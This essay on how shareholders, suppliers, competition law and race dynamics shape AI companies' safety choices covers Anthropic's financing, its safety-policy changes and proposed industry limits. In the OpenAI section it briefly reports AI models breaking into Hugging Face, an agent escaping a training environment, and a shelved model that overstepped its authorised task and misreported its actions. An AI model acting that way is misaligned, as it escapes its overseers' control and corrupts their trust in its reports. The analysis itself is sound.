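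A founder's votes don't block these suits. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors went on trial in Delaware, where shareholders sought $8 billion for the company over claims that the defendants had let it violate a privacy agreement with federal regulators. The defendants settled on the second day, so the court never decided whether they had failed in their duty. SpaceX's shareholders may have a harder time, because the company is incorporated in Texas, whose courts do not have to follow Delaware's precedents. Since 2025 Texas has also allowed listed companies to require that shareholders own up to 3 percent of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $30 billion.

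Regulators can constrain a founder-controlled company without owning shares or getting the founder's consent. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group that proposed the report on AI data at Meta, pointed out that European authorities had fined the company €1.2 billion over privacy. The fine equals less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. But when Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to stop training AI on Europeans' posts, the company waited about a year before going ahead, longer than any delay its shareholders have obtained.

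## Investors and computing suppliers as owners

Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their AI development with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside money, and some of their largest backers are strategic investors, companies that invest partly to gain a customer, a supplier or access to technology. Microsoft, Google and Amazon cannot elect directors at either company, but they supply computing that OpenAI and Anthropic could not quickly replace, and their contracts give them influence beyond what their shares provide.

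### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

After the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's business, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to The Decoder. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors, so Microsoft's influence comes mainly from its contract with OpenAI and the computing power it supplies.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally licensed only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts OpenAI's promise that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity", not investors. The board could therefore cut off OpenAI's largest investor from the company's most valuable technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. This was a strange lever for safety, because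 a declaration would have changed who could use a system without making anyone test it longer. The arrangement also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

Microsoft and OpenAI weakened the clause in October 2025, after it had been a sticking point in their negotiations. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would lose some exclusive rights once the panel agreed, but its licence to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI noted that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power.

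In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI said that month that the AGI clause in their agreement was unchanged, but they dropped it two months later. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

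Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft now has a financial stake in how AGI is defined, which should make an honest assessment easier. But the nonprofit gave up its power to keep AGI from Microsoft, and in return OpenAI's business gained the freedom to use other computing suppliers. In a crisis, that freedom may be more useful than the power the nonprofit gave up, because a future board might have another supplier to turn to, which OpenAI's directors did not have in November 2023.

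### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic already buys from several suppliers, most of which also own part of it. Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into the company, and their non-voting shares were worth about $308 billion at the listing price, according to Lichtenberg's calculations from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The $51 billion includes about $10 billion that Google spent in a private sale alongside the listing. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in that sale. The table shows what Anthropic has promised three of its suppliers and what they have promised in return.

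| Supplier | Stake after the listing | What Anthropic must pay | Further financing on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4 percent | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, tied to revenue targets and conditions in computing contracts |
| Amazon | 14.6 percent | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
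| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of shares | Quarterly rent on leased equipment | Up to $42 billion, usable only for that rent |

Amazon also holds loans that it can convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but a contractual limit, which Amazon can waive, prevents that for now. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) put the conversion price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, compared with the $83 a share that the public paid.

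Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the computing. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem. Spread evenly, the minimums come to about $2.3 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe the two companies nearly $14 billion during a six-month pause in training. It could still use the computing to serve customers or run safety tests.

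Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI business is more flexible. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to save money during a pause, but Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, could also cancel to take away a large part of Anthropic's computing.

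The financing terms can also make caution more expensive. Google can defer money tied to targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, so a long delay that reduced sales could leave Anthropic without that funding when it needed cash. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports from the filing that missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements and endanger its access to computing.

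For now Anthropic has enough money to resist pressure. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September. If a delayed release cost Anthropic half of its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion, the $8.4 billion loss would be about 3 percent of those two sums combined. The suppliers' terms would matter much more if growth stalled for a year or two, because the commitments total roughly $900 billion and customers can mostly leave at short notice. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

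### How the money goes round

Critics call deals like these circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. Google's purchase at the listing shows how.

1. Google paid Anthropic about $10 billion for roughly 120 million shares.
2. Anthropic added the cash to its general funds, which it plans to spend partly on computing.
3. Anthropic pays Google at least $121.3 billion over 88 months, an average of $1.4 billion a month. Google's $10 billion would cover about seven months of that.
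4. Google counts the payments as revenue as it supplies the computing. If Anthropic uses the computing to grow, Google's shares in it also rise in value.

Google's sales figures alone could make demand for computing look stronger than it is, because some of the money Anthropic spends with Google may have come from Google. But Google's investment could cover only part of the contract. It has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, including its purchase at the listing. Even if Anthropic spent all of that on the contract, it would still owe Google about $88 billion, which would have to come from customers and other investors. The need to raise that money puts Anthropic under commercial pressure. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

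Broadcom's loan is more circular, because no cash moves. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent, and Broadcom accepts a promise to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent, rent of $1 billion would become a debt of about $1.31 billion after three years. Loans made while Anthropic is in breach of its obligations carry 13 percent interest, which would increase the same rent to $1.47 billion.

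Suppliers depend on Anthropic too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that a separate company bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic, and that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that company's debt. Broadcom could lose heavily if Anthropic stopped paying, so it has reason to renegotiate before it forces a default. A threat to cut Anthropic off would be less credible for the same reason.

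### A takeover that the owners would regret

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of market pressure to erode a company's social purpose even when its owners value that purpose. Their main example is a takeover.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each owned by a different person. The company is worth $100 a share if it is run carefully and $120 if it is run carelessly, because the public bears the damage. A bidder who plans to run it carelessly offers $110 a share. Each owner would give up $30 to keep the company carefully run. If the owners decided together, they would refuse the offer, since each would gain $10 and lose something they value at $30.

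But each owner decides alone. If one sale has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, an owner who feels responsible only for that chance will count the $30 harm as $30 divided by 10,000, or less than a cent. The extra $10 outweighs that, so everyone sells. The bidder pays $110 million for a company that it can make worth $120 million. Holding out for $120 would not help, because the example assumes that the bidder, once in control, could force the remaining owners to sell at $110.

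The threat of a takeover bid alone may lead directors who want to keep their jobs to cut back on safety, leaving a bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that many directors do this even without a bidder, because they wrongly think the law requires them to maximise the share price.

Founders can block a takeover with charter provisions, shares with extra votes or a board that shareholders do not elect, but these protections work only as long as the people who hold them are willing to use them. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not elect any of the seven directors on its own. At OpenAI, a sale would need the Foundation's approval, and at Meta it would need Zuckerberg's.

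*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that limits on shareholders do not address a bigger danger from "superstakeholders", groups such as employees and suppliers that a company needs and has also given a large stake in its future profits. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic limited what shareholders could do but gave shares to people who could press for profit in other ways. The chapter relies heavily on Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft and the staff defeated a board that no shareholder could remove.

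That episode is evidence that suppliers and staff can be powerful, but weaker evidence that their power came from their shares. Microsoft's power came from its computers, its licence and its ability to hire all the staff. Anthropic would owe Google the same minimum payments if Google owned no shares, and Google would still want Anthropic to grow as a customer. A founder who gave suppliers no equity would therefore remove only part of the pressure they can exert.

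Strategic investors do not all want speed, and what they want can change with their own products. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic but also sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that buy Claude. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, or $75 billion, Google would lose about $10 billion on its stake but might win some of Anthropic's customers. Without the stake, it would have less reason to mind the delay.

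### Selling or speaking up

Investors who dislike how a company behaves can sell their shares, which economists call exit, or try to change the company by voting or negotiating, which they call voice. Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales found in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that voice leads to the best result for society when most investors hold diversified portfolios and care at least somewhat about the harm a company causes. Exit usually doesn't, because less scrupulous investors buy the shares.

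Suppose the company in the example is already careless. Some owners sell in protest, and the price falls from $120 to $117. Becoming careful would cost $20 a share, so managers who care only about the price will not do so to recover $3. A vote would turn out differently, because one owner's vote matters only if it decides the result. In that case both the $20 cost and the $30 harm are at stake, so an owner who counts the harm will vote for care. In the takeover, by contrast, sellers could collect their $10 while telling themselves that their own sale made no difference. If most owners are selfish, a vote will keep the careless policy, and Broccardo and colleagues found that selling in protest then does more good.

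Anthropic's public shareholders can sell on any trading day, but they cannot win a general vote unless the founders are divided. Amazon and Google have no vote but can bargain whenever Anthropic wants more chips or money. So investors whose other business depends on Anthropic's growth have the most influence, much more than a pension fund that worries about harm across the whole economy.

In October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension investments, asked Anthropic to postpone its initial public offering until it had addressed its own concerns about safety and governance. Wallstreetcn's *纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* reported that the city's exposure was less than $10 million, which is under 0.001 percent of the company's value. Anthropic began talking to Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead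 of its IPO* (2026). On 2 November he renewed his warnings and objected to weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). The offering went ahead on 19 November.

Stronger shareholder rights would give more say to funds like Levine's that want more safety at Anthropic, but also to investors who object to costly delays. Whether this made Anthropic more careful would depend on which group was larger.

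### What a listing makes a company disclose

A company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts every year, shorter reports every quarter and prompt notice of certain major events. It also faces more lawsuits over what it tells investors. People who bought shares in its public offering can sue if the registration statement was misleading about something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Shareholders must show intent or recklessness to sue over most later statements.

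Suppose Anthropic had falsely stated in its prospectus that it tested every model for the ability to help make biological weapons. If the shares fell from $83 to $63 when the truth came out, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering could claim up to about $22.5 billion. Anthropic would owe less if it could show that something else caused part of the fall. A vaguer claim, such as being "committed to safety", would be much harder to sue over because courts often treat such claims as too general for investors to rely on. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company reason to check its specific safety claims, but also to make fewer of them.

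This liability applies to false statements about danger, so a company that honestly describes a reckless plan has a good defence against its investors. Mills counted 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that its models' abilities may improve faster than its safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to anyone but investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

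Anthropic also warned investors that safety might cost them money. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its directors' balancing duty. Inside, the company says that customers could delay or cancel purchases because it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a costly precaution surprised them. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, that could make caution harder later, because investors who had expected an ordinary company might sue over an expensive pause.

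The filing made public many, but not all, of the supply and financing terms that outsiders need to judge this pressure. Rijo found that Anthropic had redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, using a rule that lets companies omit confidential terms they consider immaterial to investors. Without those targets, outsiders can't work out how long a pause would have to last before Google could withhold its money. Regulators could ask for the targets privately, or require companies to publish any financing term that a safety delay might trigger.

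### Competition law as a lever

Competition authorities can examine a partnership without owning shares or waiting for the company to list. They usually worry that a powerful supplier will favour its own products or weaken a rival. According to Anthropic's prospectus, cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns that these companies can see its prices and might give their own computing needs priority. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

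The inquiry led to a staff report by the FTC (2025) on the partnerships of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft with AI developers. A staff report can draw attention to a problem but does not require a company to change a contract. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. Giving investors non-voting shares can help keep a partnership below such thresholds for merger review. In the United States, buyers of non-voting shares generally do not have to notify the authorities in advance, although the authorities can still challenge a purchase that harms competition.

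A competition authority that won a case could forbid exclusive contracts, stop suppliers from passing a customer's secrets to their own AI teams, or limit further investment. If developers could switch suppliers more easily, no single supplier could pressure a cautious board by threatening to shut the company down. But competition law aims to increase rivalry, which could also make each developer more afraid of falling behind. Blocking investment from Google or Amazon might make Anthropic depend more on investors who want quick growth. The most useful remedies for safety would reduce a supplier's power over a developer without cutting off the developer's access to computing.

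The FTC also has consumer protection powers, which it has used more directly. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). That investigation concerns harm to consumers, so it could expose a dangerous practice without changing who finances the companies.

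## Safety promises under competition

Rivals put as much pressure on AI companies to hurry as investors and suppliers do. A company that holds back a model for safety may lose customers, researchers and funding to one that doesn't. Whether it keeps its safety promises therefore depends on how much of that loss it will accept.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this competitive pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

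Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team dislikes seeing a rival succeed. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The follower's expected payoff would then be about s − D. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as

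s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. If it took more care, the follower would overtake it, and if it took less, it would run extra risk for no gain. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.3.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

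Doubling the lead to 0.6 would make the race as safe as halving e. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If e = 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The risk would be lower, at 50 and 80 percent, if no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, because teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions.

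### What the model leaves out

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure D or e for real companies. The model also assumes a single race that ends when someone wins, but AI companies release new systems every few months, so a company that falls behind can catch up, which should make it less desperate. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas in reality they may also help a company sell more of its product and face fewer lawsuits.

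Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that in a disaster each team loses everything it could have won, but shareholders' losses are limited. It also assumes that teams can simply choose to take precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to make progress on safety before each new level of capability arrives, so the necessary precautions may not exist yet. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe, because a player's own restraint does not protect it from a rival's accident.

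Suppose the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is ahead by 0.3, e = 1, and the leader publicly commits to complete safety. The follower can then win with a safety level just below 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls from 70 percent to about 30 percent.

If a third team joins, level with the follower, neither of the two has a lead over the other, so both cut their precautions to nothing and disaster is certain. One company's caution can therefore make everyone safer or less safe, depending on which rivals are close behind and how they respond.

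### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

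The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model was far from the danger thresholds. It also extended the time between some full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that might reach it. Two months later it decided that its current security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

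Anthropic gave reasons for each change, saying, for example, that frequent assessments had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But with fewer fixed tests and deadlines, outsiders found it harder to tell whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

Anthropic (2026) dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, announced on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

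This is the race with three teams. Anthropic's argument is strong if several less careful companies are close behind and would carry on regardless, but weaker if the nearest rival cuts corners mainly because it fears Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before the promise had required a pause of that kind.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version also includes three commitments that depend on competitors.

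| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All leading competitors can make such an argument | To be at least as careful as they are | Yes, until it is |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

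The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

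Under the new policy, if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to order an outside review of a risk report. The trust can act directly on few other decisions about models. But the board can rewrite the policy without the trustees' consent, as long as it consults them first.

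Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One wrote in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. That goes too far, because a published policy lets employees and journalists notice when a company lowers its standards. But Anthropic had a public benefit purpose and a board partly chosen by disinterested trustees, and it still withdrew its best-known safety promise when keeping it began to look bad for its business.

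### OpenAI's exception and the model it shelved

OpenAI never ruled out responding to its rivals. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

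The clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's new policy also considers what competitors may build soon. A forecast is easier to dispute or distort than a release. But a company that waits for a release may already have lost the lead that would have let it be careful.

In 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its AI training as a precaution, without any agreement from its rivals. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI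 added protections against harmful hacking. It later said it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped a training environment.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes as tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported its actions honestly.

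OpenAI gave up a product launch because of alignment tests, which is better evidence of restraint than any written policy. The cost was probably modest, though. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI was also already short of computing power, and that month it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since many customers would not want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

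The company also had a reputation to repair. Sam Altman said that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The episode suggests that a leading company will accept a delay of weeks, perhaps a month or two, when the problem is visible and the public is watching. It provides little evidence that OpenAI would let a competitor take a lasting lead, or would shelve a model that pleased its users but endangered other people.

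### Limits agreed among companies

Altman seems to have doubted that OpenAI could do much more alone. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The race model explains the appeal of coordinating. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. If both agreed to take every precaution, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 40 percent to zero.

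But the follower could do even better by cheating. If it secretly cut its safety level to just below 0.7, it would win the race and expect a payoff of about 0.7. The agreement will hold only if the leader can detect this in time to respond, so the companies need something they can measure.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, with each company promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Researchers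 often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal does little to stop the follower from cheating.

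Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could obey the limit by stopping pretraining just short of it, then make its models much more capable by using the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore warned that the limit would be easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

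Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff. Several measures would be harder to game than one, and evaluators inside the company could notice a change of strategy that the published numbers concealed. But they would need access at every company in the agreement, and so far Anthropic can promise it only for itself. Dario Amodei wants legislation to require such checks.

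Publishing these figures also has a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could make a race more dangerous if no agreement follows, because companies that learn they are evenly matched may cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. AI companies already learn a good deal from testing each other's products, so the extra danger is probably small.

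### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a deal to limit output as illegal without hearing justifications. If AI companies agreed not to sell models above a certain capability, or to delay releases together, a court could see that as a similar restriction. The court might instead weigh the effects of the agreement, but safety would not necessarily count in the agreement's favour.

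The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the law assumes competition is beneficial, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed not to race because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

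Companies have several legally safer options. Each can set limits independently, as Pachocki suggested, or respond to what it observes, as Anthropic's policy provides. Such decisions are not in themselves an agreement, although a public invitation to slow down, followed by matching announcements, might be evidence of one. Companies can usually develop common tests and share warnings about accidents, provided they don't also discuss prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

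A broad antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements would be risky. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to settle on a low standard or keep out new competitors. Any exemption should therefore cover only specific precautions and let an independent regulator see the terms.

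### Giving rivals a stake in each other's success

A company can also make the race safer by giving its rivals less reason to fear its success. Suppose two companies care only about money, so e = 1, and each promises that if it wins, it will give the other a fraction r of its winnings. The winner keeps 1 − r and the loser gets r, so enmity falls to

e = 1 − r/(1 − r).

If each company promised a third of its winnings, e would fall to 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would drop from 70 to 40 percent. A promise of 10 percent would reduce it only to 66 percent, so small pledges achieve little.

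Owning shares in a rival works similarly. Google holds 13.4 percent of Anthropic. If Anthropic led Google by 0.3 and the two were racing for equal prizes, that stake would lower Google's e from 1 to about 0.87 and the chance of disaster to 65 percent. The effect is small because Google would keep all its own winnings if it overtook Anthropic.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study pledges by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits. If the winner gives a third of its profits to the public, a rival that cares only about its own profits still gets nothing, so its enmity doesn't change. The pledge helps if the rival's leaders value what the public would gain, or if they mainly fear that the winner will keep all the wealth and power for itself. No payment will remove personal distrust of the kind that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed.

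OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further than sharing profits by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If the follower joined the leader, the combined team's nearest rival would be the next competitor. With that competitor 0.6 behind and e = 1, the chance of disaster would be 40 percent, compared with 70 percent when the nearest rival was 0.3 behind.

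But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and no rival could easily force it to keep the promise. OpenAI now has investors who paid for a chance to win, and it has committed to buying enormous amounts of computing. Its *Our principles* contains a weaker statement, that the company expects periods when it will need to work with other AGI efforts before going further. Competition authorities might also block a merger of the two leading developers, and they would have good reason to. Altman and Brockman themselves argue that competition helps prevent concentration of power, and a combined company would have no close rival to expose its mistakes.

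Any arrangement among American companies also has to allow for Chinese developers, several of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead may be longer. They would probably stay ahead if they all delayed for several weeks, but a year's delay would give Chinese developers time to catch up unless those developers delayed too.

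## Employees as a check on their companies

The race among AI companies also gives their employees power, because few people know how to train the most advanced models and every leading developer wants to hire them. A researcher who objects to a decision can resign and take years of experience elsewhere, while a shareholder can only sell the shares to someone else, which leaves the company's money and staff unchanged. Researchers also see test results long before shareholders do, and they can act without owning a minimum stake. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped force out most of the board, which no shareholder had the power to remove.

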